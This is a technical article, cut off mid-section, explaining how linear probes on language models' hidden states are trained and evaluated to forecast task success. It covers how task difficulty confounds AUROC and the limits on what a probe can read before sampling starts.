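# Can linear probes on a language model's internal states forecast whether it will succeed at a task?

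## What a probe is, and what would make its prediction a forecast

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations, leaving the network unchanged. In a language model, these activations are the vectors of numbers that the model computes as it turns a prompt into an answer. Researchers have trained probes to identify properties such as a word's part of speech or a sentence's tense. More recently, they have trained probes to predict whether the model will answer a question correctly, sometimes using only activations from before it starts answering.

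An early warning of failure would be useful because long answers cost money, and an operator could stop the run, try again or pass the question to a stronger model. But hard questions differ from easy ones in topic, wording and length, the activations reflect those differences, and models fail more often on hard questions. A probe can therefore score well by detecting difficulty alone, and its output may carry no information about how one particular run will end. Whether that counts as a forecast depends on what one wants to forecast, and much of the confusion comes from using "predict" for several different claims.

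### From one prompt to ten different answers

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer updates every vector using that vector and those at earlier positions. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state, and a probe takes hidden states as input.

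At the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to these probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model computes the next set of probabilities from the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values favour the most likely tokens, and at 0 the program always picks the most likely one.

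Suppose a model is asked ten times to count the positive integers below 1,000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. Of the 999 integers, 499 are even and 199 are multiples of 5. Subtracting both counts removes the 99 multiples of 10 twice, so the last step is to add 99 back, which gives 400. Seven attempts reach 400, and the other three leave out the last step and end at 301. The model and the prompt are the same every time, but each token is drawn at random. At some point in each failed attempt, the draw produced a different token than in a successful one, perhaps "so" instead of "but", and the text that followed also differed because every later token depends on the text so far.

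The model's success rate on this problem is thus about 0.7. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) defines the expected success rate as the probability that a freshly sampled answer is correct, and estimates it by the share of correct answers among K samples. This estimate is rough when K is small, because its standard error is √(s(1−s)/K), where s is the true rate. For a true rate of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.14 with ten samples and 0.06 with fifty. Seven correct answers out of ten are therefore also compatible with a true rate of 0.5.

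The hidden states over the prompt depend only on the prompt and the model's fixed weights, so they are identical in all ten attempts, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. The attempts begin to differ with the first sampled token.

### How researchers train a probe

The name "probe" goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers rather than language models. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer and compared these classifiers to thermometers, which take readings without influencing the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error rate fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block probed, with a drop at almost every step. They used the probes as a diagnostic, to show where in the network the image classes became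 easy to separate. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea itself to two 2015 papers that used classifiers to recover grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors.

To predict success, researchers keep the method and change the label. They collect many attempts, record a hidden state h from each, and mark each attempt as a success or a failure under a fixed scoring rule. The usual probe is logistic regression:

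score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of each number times its weight. The constant b shifts this total, and the sigmoid function σ converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. A shifted total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, 0.85 gives 0.70 and −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average penalty, which is −log(score) for a success and −log(1 − score) for a failure. As Alain and Bengio point out, this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum. If the target is a success rate rather than a single outcome, researchers can use linear regression instead.

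Researchers also have to choose which layer and token position to probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues try many layers and several positions at the end of the prompt, just before the answer starts. They choose among them by five-fold cross-validation, which means they divide the training data into five parts, train on four, check on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used for checking. The final test needs data that played no role in the choice, because the layer that scores best out of many on one dataset will look somewhat better than it is.

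A probe with several thousand weights can fit a few hundred cases perfectly even if their labels are random, so its accuracy on its training data means very little. Testing it on new attempts at the same tasks can also mislead. If a researcher trains it on six attempts at the counting problem and tests it on the other four, the probe can predict those four results by detecting which problem it is and reproducing the success rate from training. Holding out whole tasks, with all their attempts, prevents this.

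The probe is kept linear because a more flexible classifier might compute the prediction itself, and its success would then reflect the classifier's power more than anything in the hidden state. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who trained probes a second time on randomised labels that a probe could match only by memorising. Linear probes tended to do much worse on the random labels than on the real ones, and flexible probes showed a smaller gap. However, a linear probe will miss any information about success that the state encodes nonlinearly, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent.

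### Measuring how well the scores rank

The standard measure in this literature is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model attempts six different problems once each:

| Problem | Probe's score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | success |
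| B | 0.7 | success |
| C | 0.6 | failure |
| D | 0.4 | success |
| E | 0.3 | failure |
| F | 0.2 | failure |

Three successes and three failures make nine pairs of one success and one failure. A and B each outrank all three failures. D outranks E and F but falls below C. Eight of the nine pairs are therefore in the correct order, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. A perfect ranking would give 1, and a score unrelated to the outcome would give about 0.5.

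AUROC needs no cut-off. With a cut-off at 0.5, the same scores would classify only four of the six problems correctly. A probe also can't get a high AUROC just because the model usually succeeds. If a model solves 90% of problems, always guessing "success" is 90% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5. However, AUROC doesn't measure whether the scores make sense as probabilities, so dividing every score in the table by ten would leave it at 0.89.

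### Early work on models predicting their own success

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, applied this kind of measurement to a model's knowledge of its own abilities. They sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 for each of a large set of trivia questions, then trained the model to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. The predictor from their largest model (52 billion parameters) had an AUROC of 0.864 at separating held-out trivia questions that the model answered correctly more than half the time from the rest. The same predictor, trained only on trivia, had an AUROC of 0.624 on grade-school maths problems.

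The team added an output to the model and trained the whole model along with it, so this was not a linear probe in the strict sense. The result shows what a model can be trained to predict, but leaves open how much of that information an unchanged model's hidden states already contain.

They also raised the objection that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for anyone. To test this, they took two models, A and B, with the same architecture and roughly equal ability but different pretraining data, and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A answered correctly and 0.408 on those only B did. B's average was 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. The gap of about six percentage points showed some model-specific signal. In a second experiment, they trained each model to predict the other's successes. A and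 B predicted A's successes equally well (0.863), but B predicted its own successes better than A did (0.872 against 0.846). Most of what P(IK) captured was therefore difficulty that the two models had in common.

Difficulty in this sense depends on the whole prompt. The 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% for an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Adding the relevant Wikipedia article before the question raised P(IK) to 78%.

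### Six things that "the state predicts the outcome" can mean

Suppose the counting problem is one of 500 maths problems, and the model attempts each one ten times. A researcher reports that the hidden state predicts whether the model will succeed. This could mean any of the following, from the weakest claim to the strongest.

1. *The state correlates with the outcome in the data at hand.* The researcher fits a probe to all 5,000 attempts and finds that successes have higher scores on average. With thousands of weights to adjust, almost any dataset would produce this. Other fields have long had trouble here. Poldrack, Huckins and Varoquaux (2020), in *Establishment of Best Practices for Evidence for Prediction*, a review of research on predicting psychiatric illness and treatment outcomes, warn that studies have claimed prediction when they had shown only correlation within their own sample.

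2. *It predicts on unseen tasks.* The researcher trains on 400 problems and tests on the other 100. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argues that explanatory power does not imply predictive power and that a test of prediction needs data which played no part in fitting the model. The gap can be wide even when the correlation is real. Sperber, Gallucci and colleagues (2025), in *The challenge of long-term stroke outcome prediction*, studied 685 stroke patients and found statistically significant links between the location of the brain damage and the patients' condition three months later. Yet when they used the same scans to predict that condition in patients left out of training, the results were generally close to chance.

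3. *It does so before the answer is settled.* Shmueli gives the example of wine. The barrel helps to explain why a wine turned out well, but it is no help to someone who must predict the quality while the grapes are still on the vine. In the counting problem, a hidden state from just after the model has written "301" separates failures from successes very well and comes too late. A state from one line earlier can be too late as well, if the attempt has already skipped the last step and only the subtraction remains. Information that reaches the probe in this way, and that would be missing when a real prediction is due, is leakage.

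4. *It adds to what the task or the text already tells.* To show this, the researcher needs rivals that use no hidden states of the current attempt. A difficulty baseline uses the problem itself, or the success rate of other attempts at it. A text-reader baseline is a classifier that reads the same visible text as the model. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has trained on test questions, sets the same kind of requirement: one of its controls is the strongest classifier that the authors can build from surface differences in the text.

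5. *It separates attempts at the same task.* Among the ten attempts at the counting problem, the seven that reach 400 should tend to have higher scores than the three that reach 301. There are 21 such pairs. A probe on the prompt gives all ten attempts the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC within this task is exactly 0.5, however good the probe may be across the other 499 problems.

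6. *The model itself uses it.* A probe and the model come out of separate training runs, and Belinkov stresses that a probe's success does not show that the property it recovers plays any part in the model's own output. In one experiment he describes, probes recovered linguistic properties from models whose training task gave them no reason to represent those properties. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accordingly treats what probes find as hypotheses. To test them, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the behaviour changes too.

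A hidden state is a fixed function of the text so far, so it contains no information about the outcome that the text lacks. But it may put that information in a more usable form. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of raw image data. The printout contains more information, but a person could see the danger only in the photograph. Likewise, a hidden state may hold signs of coming failure in a form that a linear classifier can use, even if finding them in the text would take great skill. Saying that a probe adds to the text therefore means that it adds to what a particular baseline could extract from the text, and a stronger baseline may shrink or remove the advantage.

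The claims are ordered by ambition, but a study can support a later claim without supporting an earlier one. A probe on finished answers may separate successful from failed attempts at the same task extremely well without forecasting anything. A forecast also doesn't require the model to use the direction the probe found, because a signal can be a useful warning of failure without causing it.

Here, a forecast is a score for an unseen case that is fixed before the outcome is settled or stated, and is more accurate than any prediction that could be made without the hidden state. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026) uses the word instead of "predicting" for a related reason: in machine learning, "predicting" also refers to a network producing its ordinary output.

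### Forecasting a task and forecasting an attempt

Predicting difficulty is still useful. A probe that correctly ranks 100 new problems by how often the model will solve them has made a real forecast, provided that it beats the difficulty baseline. This is a task-level forecast, which gives each task one number that applies to every attempt. Someone deciding which problems to send to a more expensive model needs this kind of forecast, and Lugoloobi and colleagues use their probes this way.

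An attempt-level forecast separates the successful attempts at a task from the failed ones. It adds little when the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, because a task-level forecast already predicts the result of almost every attempt. But if the model solves a counting problem in seven of ten attempts, a perfect task-level forecast gives each attempt a 0.7 probability of success, which doesn't help identify the three failures.

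Kadavath and colleagues relay an example from the researcher Owain Evans that shows how different it can be to predict a model's success rate on a problem and to predict whether a single attempt will succeed. If a model is asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100 and picks a number at random, it will be right about three times in four. Anyone can forecast that rate, but nobody can tell from the prompt whether the next number will be composite. Evidence about a single attempt can only come after sampling begins. A study that pools attempts at many problems into one AUROC mixes the two kinds of prediction, and a high AUROC may come entirely from ranking the problems by how often the model solves them.

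## What a probe's score can measure in principle

A pooled AUROC mixes two comparisons, and counting pairs shows in what proportion. Every success–failure pair comes either from one task or from two different tasks, so the pooled value is a weighted average:

A_pool = w·A_within + (1 − w)·A_cross.

A_within is the AUROC over pairs from the same task, A_cross is the AUROC over pairs from different tasks, and w is the share of all pairs that come from the same task. If task t has S_t successes and F_t failures, and the dataset has S successes and F failures, then w = Σ S_t·F_t / (S·F).

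Two papers from autumn 2026 derive this split. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, applies it to mathematical reasoning. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, apply it to agents, which are language models that use software tools to work on a task over many steps.

### Two tasks, twenty attempts

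Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the split with two programming tasks from Django, a web framework. The same agent attempts each task ten times. It solves django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. A predictor receives only these success rates and nothing about the attempts, so it gives every attempt at django-10914 a score of 0.9 and every attempt at django-10973 a score of 0.1. The ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs:

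| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Correctly ordered (ties count half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10914 | 10914 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
| 10973 | 10973 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |
| 10914 | 10973 | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| 10973 | 10914 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100 = 0.90. Eighteen of the 100 pairs compare two attempts at the same task, so w = 0.18, and all eighteen are ties, so A_within = 0.5. Of the other 82 pairs, 81 are in the correct order, so A_cross = 81/82, or about 0.988. The formula gives the same total, 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 81/82 = 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90. Despite the high AUROC, this predictor cannot help find the one failure among the ten attempts at django-10914, because it gives all ten the same score.

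With more tasks, w shrinks quickly. If a dataset has T tasks with the same number of attempts each, and p_t is the share of successes at task t, the formula for w becomes

w = (1/T) × [average of p_t(1 − p_t)] / [p̄(1 − p̄)],

where p̄ is the average success rate. The ratio of the two brackets is never more than 1, so w is at most 1/T. In the Django example the ratio is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, and dividing by two tasks gives 0.18. A benchmark with 250 tasks like the first and 250 like the second would have w = 0.36/500, or 0.00072. The predictor's pooled AUROC would still be 0.90. For a real dataset with ten attempts at each of 500 software tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report almost the same weight, 0.00068.

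More attempts per task don't help, because they add pairs within tasks and pairs across tasks in the same proportion. With only one attempt per task, every p_t is 0 or 1, so each product p_t(1 − p_t) is zero and w = 0, meaning that no pair compares two attempts at the same task. Bulut concludes that even a high pooled AUROC from this design cannot by itself show that a probe has detected anything about the attempt. The researcher can still compare the probe with a difficulty baseline, but a probe that beats the baseline may simply have estimated difficulty better.

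The formula divides pairs by whether both attempts come from the same task, not by what information the probe uses to rank them. A probe that detects when an attempt is going wrong will also rank pairs from different tasks better, and a perfect one would have an AUROC of 1 on both kinds of pair. A pooled AUROC higher than difficulty alone could produce would therefore be evidence of attempt-level information. The maximum from difficulty alone is 0.90 in the Django example, and estimating it for a real benchmark requires several attempts per task.

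A probe can also have a low pooled AUROC when its attempt-level forecast is good. For example, a probe could give the successes at django-10914 a score of 0.4 and the failure 0.3, but give the success at django-10973 a score of 0.9 and the failures 0.8. It would order all 18 same-task pairs correctly but only one of the 82 cross-task pairs, so its pooled AUROC would be 0.19. The probe would still work very well for an operator who only wanted to know which attempt at a given task to trust.

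A_within is an average that weights tasks unequally. With ten attempts per task, a task that the model solves five times contributes 25 pairs, one that it solves nine times contributes nine, and one that it always or never solves contributes none. A_within therefore mostly reflects tasks that the model solves about half the time, and a strong signal on a few tasks that it almost always or almost never solves may barely affect the average. If the data come from several models, the researcher must also compare only attempts by the same model. Otherwise a probe can score well by detecting which attempts came from the weaker model.

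### The leave-one-out trap

The predictor in the Django example has an unfair advantage, because the success rate it uses to score each attempt includes that attempt's own outcome. The usual remedy is the leave-one-out rate, the success rate of all the *other* attempts at the task. This is a sensible difficulty baseline for pooled AUROC, but it fails badly within a task.

The model solves the counting problem in seven of ten attempts, and the leave-one-out rate scores each attempt by the success rate of the other nine. A successful attempt scores 6/9, or 0.67, because the other nine contain six successes. A failed attempt scores 7/9, or 0.78, because the other nine contain all seven. Every failure outranks every success, so all 21 success-failure pairs are in the wrong order. The same happens with any number of attempts k and successes s, because a success scores (s − 1)/(k − 1) and a failure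 scores s/(k − 1), which is higher by 1/(k − 1). As Bulut points out, the within-task AUROC of the leave-one-out rate is therefore 0 by construction.

The right baseline for within-task AUROC is 0.5, which is chance, not this 0. Against 0, a probe at chance would look very impressive. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues get 0.5 by giving all attempts at a task the same ordinary average. For pooled AUROC they use the leave-one-out rate, so that an attempt's outcome can't help to predict itself. But leaving out the scored attempt lowers pooled AUROC too. In the two-task example it falls from 0.90 to 0.81, because the 18 ties become 18 errors. It is also 0.81 in the benchmark with 250 tasks of each kind, because a failure at one task then outranks a success at any other task with the same success rate. On tau2-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, they report a median pooled AUROC of 0.855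 for leave-one-out rates across 18 combinations of domain, model and agent set-up. The median is 0.954 for rates that include the scored attempt, but that figure is inflated because each outcome helps to predict itself.

This problem is harder to notice when a researcher feeds the leave-one-out rate into a classifier together with the hidden state. Within a task, successful attempts have a lower rate than failed ones because each attempt's own outcome is left out. A classifier that can estimate the task's difficulty from the hidden state could learn to predict success when the rate is slightly lower than that difficulty implies. It would then be using each attempt's own outcome to predict that outcome, which is leakage even though the researcher removed the outcome from the attempt's score. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report no within-task AUROC for their combined predictor for this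 reason. A researcher can avoid the leakage by using some attempts to estimate each task's success rate and testing only on the rest, so that every tested attempt at a task receives the same baseline.

### Before the first token

A probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt gives both attempts in every same-task pair the same score, as in the counting problem. No improvement to the probe can change this, because the hidden state h is a function of the prompt x alone, h = g(x), and so is any score computed from it. Attempts at the same task differ only because the sampler uses different random numbers, and under independent sampling these numbers are unrelated to x and to each other.

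The same limit would apply to a nonlinear probe, even a deep network that read every layer at every prompt position. The conditional mutual information I(Y; h | x) is zero, which means that once the task x is fixed, the state h contains no information about Y, the outcome of the individual attempt.

The best prediction such a probe can make for each task is the task's true success rate. For the counting problem, this prediction has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and no prediction made before sampling starts can have a lower one.

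The probe's maximum pooled AUROC depends on the mix of tasks. If the model solved every task half the time, even a perfect estimate of success rates would have an AUROC of 0.5. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the others, the maximum would be 1. If the success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would be 5/6, or about 0.83. Two prompt probes with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.95 on different benchmarks may therefore be equally good at estimating success rates.

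The argument fails if the attempts do not share exactly the same prompt. A different timestamp, different worked examples or newly retrieved documents would change x, and a probe could then separate the attempts. The probe would still be forecasting from the prompt, but "the same task" would cover several prompts with different success rates.

### After the first token

Once the model has begun its answer, hidden states can differ between attempts, which makes it possible to forecast the success of each attempt separately. But the sampled text differs too. Suppose the counting attempt reaches a point where the sampler draws "but" with probability 0.75 and "so" with probability 0.25. After "but", 90% of attempts succeed, and after "so", 10% do. The average success rate from that point is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The hidden state just before the draw determines the odds of the two words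 and may show that success depends heavily on which is drawn, but it contains no information beyond those odds about which word the sampler will pick. The first hidden state that can reflect the choice is the one the model computes from the chosen word, which is already in the text.

A second limit follows, and it applies at every later point in the answer. After t tokens, the hidden state is h_t = g(x, y₁, …, y_t), which anyone with the text and the model's weights can recompute exactly. A reader with the weights and unlimited computing power could therefore forecast from the text anything a probe can forecast from h_t. In symbols, I(Y; h_t) ≤ I(Y; x, y₁, …, y_t).

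The inequality follows from the data-processing inequality, by which computation on data cannot add information about anything else. The unlimited reader could even ignore h_t, run the model from the current text thousands of times, and count how many continuations succeed.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proves a result of this kind for BERT, an earlier language model. BERT's internal vectors contain no more information about a sentence's syntax than the sentence itself does. The paper concludes that using a probe to find out how much information the vectors contain is pointless, because the answer is known in advance.

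The relevant quantity is the information a probe can use, rather than the total information in the model's internal states. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted message in code. In Shannon's theory, the encrypted message contains all the information in the plain text, because unlimited computation could break the code. In practice, a reader without the key can use almost none of that information until the message is decrypted.

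Their definition restricts the reader to a set V of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regressions. H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty, −log(score of the true outcome), that any predictor in V can reach without seeing any input. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest penalty with the input X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller V, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can increase usable information.

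For example, suppose a model makes a sign error at each of two steps with probability one half, independently, and succeeds if it makes no errors or two, since two sign errors cancel. A logistic regression given an indicator for each error can do no better than guess, because neither error on its own is correlated with the outcome. The usable information is 0 bits. Now suppose that one number in the hidden state records whether the running sign is correct. The same kind of classifier can predict the outcome from this number almost perfectly, so the usable information is close to 1 bit. The text already contained all the information needed to determine the outcome, but not in a form a linear classifier could use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) similarly points out that a state itself can contain a lot of information but little usable information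 if it encodes a property in a highly nonlinear form.

When a probe beats a text-reader baseline, the result reflects differences in both the input and the reader. A linear probe on a large model's hidden states benefits from all the computation the model has already done. Beating a classifier that counts words is much easier than beating another large language model trained to judge the same text. For an operator, it may not matter much whether the advantage comes from the input or the reader, since the model computes its hidden states anyway and a linear probe adds very little computation. But it matters a great deal for the claim that the hidden states contain information no reader could get from the text.

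*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to measure what a state adds to a baseline. The common method trains one probe on the state and another on the baseline, then subtracts their results. This can mislead when the state and the baseline contain different information. A state with excellent information about the current attempt but little about difficulty could score below a difficulty baseline, even though the two together would score above either alone. Conditional probing instead trains one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and state together, then takes the difference.

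The choice of method changed the findings about grammar. In RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, the common method suggested that information about parts of speech faded in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information available from the isolated word faded, while information that depended on context persisted deep into the network.

For forecasts of success, the baseline would be a prediction from the task's difficulty or from the text so far. A gain over it shows that the model's internal state adds usable information to that baseline. The gain could come from a better estimate of difficulty, unless the baseline is already each task's true success rate. In that case, it would have to come from information about the individual attempt.

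### What changes under greedy decoding

In greedy decoding (temperature 0), the model makes no random draws, so the prompt determines the whole answer, apart from small rounding differences and, for agents, changes in the outside world. Repeating an attempt gives the same text and the same hidden states, so every task's success rate is 0 or 1. A_within is undefined because no task has both a success and a failure.

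The ceiling on prompt probes also disappears. The state at the end of the prompt may now contain everything needed to determine the outcome, so a reader with unlimited computation could in principle forecast it perfectly by running the model. A linear probe may still fail, because the outcome may depend on thousands of further steps of computation and the state may not already contain the result in linear form.

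Greedy decoding removes the difference between a task-level and an attempt-level forecast, but not the difficulty confound. All pairs still compare different tasks, and a probe can order them by features that make a problem hard for any model. With only one outcome per task, the researcher also can't use repeated attempts to detect this. A greedy outcome isn't a substitute for the success rate either. The counting problem has a success rate of 0.7 at temperature 1, but greedy decoding could still produce the wrong answer, 301.

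Fixing the sampler's random seed also makes each answer reproducible, but the ceiling from independent sampling still applies across different seeds. The seed is not part of the prompt, so the state at the end of the prompt contains no information about it.

### Random labels and what they rule out

A probe's score may also reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model's internal state encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019) used random labels to check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict words' parts of speech from the internal vectors of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe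 can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the network could have learned almost any assignment of tags to words. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two accuracies *selectivity*. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units raised the network's selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

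Selectivity also changed their comparison of layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). They suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, and that the probe relies on this. A probe for success could similarly rely on the identity of the task.

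Some researchers dispute that success on random labels must come from the probe alone, since the states may also contain information that helps with the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on randomly assigned tags. That result would make it the least selective method in the paper, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

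Researchers can also randomise the model and keep the real labels. Belinkov notes that probes recover a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a probe on an untrained network above ELMo's word vectors still reached 96.3% accuracy on parts of speech. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent as controls. For success prediction, a probe on an untrained copy of the model could help check for reliance on surface features, because the untrained network still passes on the prompt's words and length. This check would not account for aspects of difficulty that only a trained model can detect.

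*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still recommends control tasks and treats high selectivity as a sign that the state encodes the target property. That inference is reasonable for parts of speech, but when the target is success, selectivity may be high because the state encodes difficulty, and a comparison with random labels can't distinguish the two.

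In the Django example, the predictor that uses only the tasks' success rates has a pooled AUROC of 0.90. If a researcher shuffles the outcomes across all 20 attempts and keeps the scores fixed, the AUROC averages 0.5. The gap of 0.40 reflects a real signal, but that signal is entirely task difficulty. The shuffle breaks every link between scores and outcomes, including the one that comes from difficulty.

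Giving each *task* a random label, as Hewitt and Liang did with words, tests whether the probe memorises tasks. If the test set contains only new tasks, memorised labels do not help, and the probe's score on the random labels falls to chance. This check is good at detecting memorisation, some kinds of leakage and errors in the code, and a study that fails it has a serious problem. Passing it does not rule out the difficulty confound, because a probe for difficulty would also pass, since difficulty carries over to new tasks.

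To control for difficulty, the outcomes have to be shuffled within each task. Nine of the ten attempts at django-10914 still count as successes, but which nine is random. The difficulty predictor keeps its 0.90 because it gives all ten attempts the same score. A probe with attempt-level information would lose its advantage on same-task pairs, and its A_within would fall to about 0.5. Bulut uses within-task shuffles to judge whether a measured A_within could be due to chance, as do Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues.

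The same idea works for other confounds. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when the researchers patch it into another computation. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the shuffle control's by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore can't fully explain the real probes' scores, but the shuffle doesn't control for other properties that successful states share, such as coming from an easier problem.

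### Decodable does not mean used

Passing all of these checks doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe found. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these models only on sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. A probe still recovered the tense of new sentences from one such model with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for a model trained on different tenses. Guessing would give 50%.

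Much of this came from the ready-made word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained a similar model on the full data with random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. That is still above chance, so they built an artificial task to test whether a network would encode pure noise. The model had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. In half of the strings, they inserted the letter *c* at a random later position. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, yet a probe could detect its presence well above chance.

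A successful probe shows only that the model's internal state encodes some property correlated with the label. A direction that predicts success might correspond to difficulty, topic, expected length or an error already made, and the probe alone cannot identify which.

Models use some, but not all, of the properties that probes can decode from their states. Belinkov describes work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed grammatical properties from a model's states by repeatedly training linear probes and projecting out the directions they found. Removing a property that the probes had recovered easily did not necessarily do much damage to the model's predictions. By contrast, when Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to correct how a model's states represented whether a subject was singular or plural, the model became better at choosing the matching verb form.

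A success probe's score can predict the outcome even if the direction it reads doesn't affect the outcome, and this is easy to overlook. The model must compute every token from its hidden states, so the states as a whole affect the outcome, but a probe reads only one direction among thousands. The prompt can influence this direction and also affect the outcome through other directions. The probe's score would then track success across tasks, but changing the state along that direction, as steering experiments do, would not change the answer.

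## Probes read before the model starts answering

The hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same for every attempt at a task, so a probe on it can only forecast how often the model will succeed. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 test such probes on mathematics, trivia, code and several kinds of behaviour. Most of the probes beat chance easily, but it is less clear how often they beat a predictor that uses only the words of the question.

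### Hard for students or hard for the model

A problem can be hard for people and easy for a model, or the reverse. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested which kind of difficulty a probe detects, using about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students. Each problem has a human difficulty score, estimated from students' results using item response theory, which places questions on a common scale. To measure how often each model solved each problem, the team sampled 50 answers per problem from two small mathematics models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7B, and five from GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that can reason at low, medium or high effort.

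They trained two linear probes on 640 problems, one to predict the human score and the other to predict the model's success rate, and tested both on 2,975 other problems. A baseline called TF-IDF used only the words of the question. It counted how often each word occurred, gave less weight to words that occur in many questions, and fitted a linear model to the weighted counts. The table shows Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings of the problems (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

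| Target and predictor | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS low | GPT-OSS medium | GPT-OSS high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, TF-IDF | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate, TF-IDF | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The probes were much better at ranking the problems by difficulty for students than by the model's own success rate. The labels may explain part of this gap. The human scores are based on many students' results, but each GPT-OSS success rate is based on only five answers, so it must be a multiple of 0.2 and has a standard error of up to 0.22. At high effort GPT-OSS solves 84% of the problems by majority vote, so most of its success rates are close to 1, and small sampling errors can easily change their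 order. Some of the fall from 0.58 to 0.40 may therefore come from noisier rankings rather than from the hidden states. Sampling error explains less of the gap for the Qwen models, because their success rates are based on 50 answers and have a standard error of at most 0.07.

At all three reasoning effort levels, a probe trained on GPT-OSS's own results predicted its success more accurately than the students' scores did. The correlation between the probe's predicted difficulty and the human scores fell from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort. However, GPT-OSS still wrote longer reasoning on problems that students found hard, including problems well within its abilities.

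The probe had therefore learned something beyond how hard people find each problem. But this comparison does not show whether other language models would fail on the same problems.

### When word counts do as well

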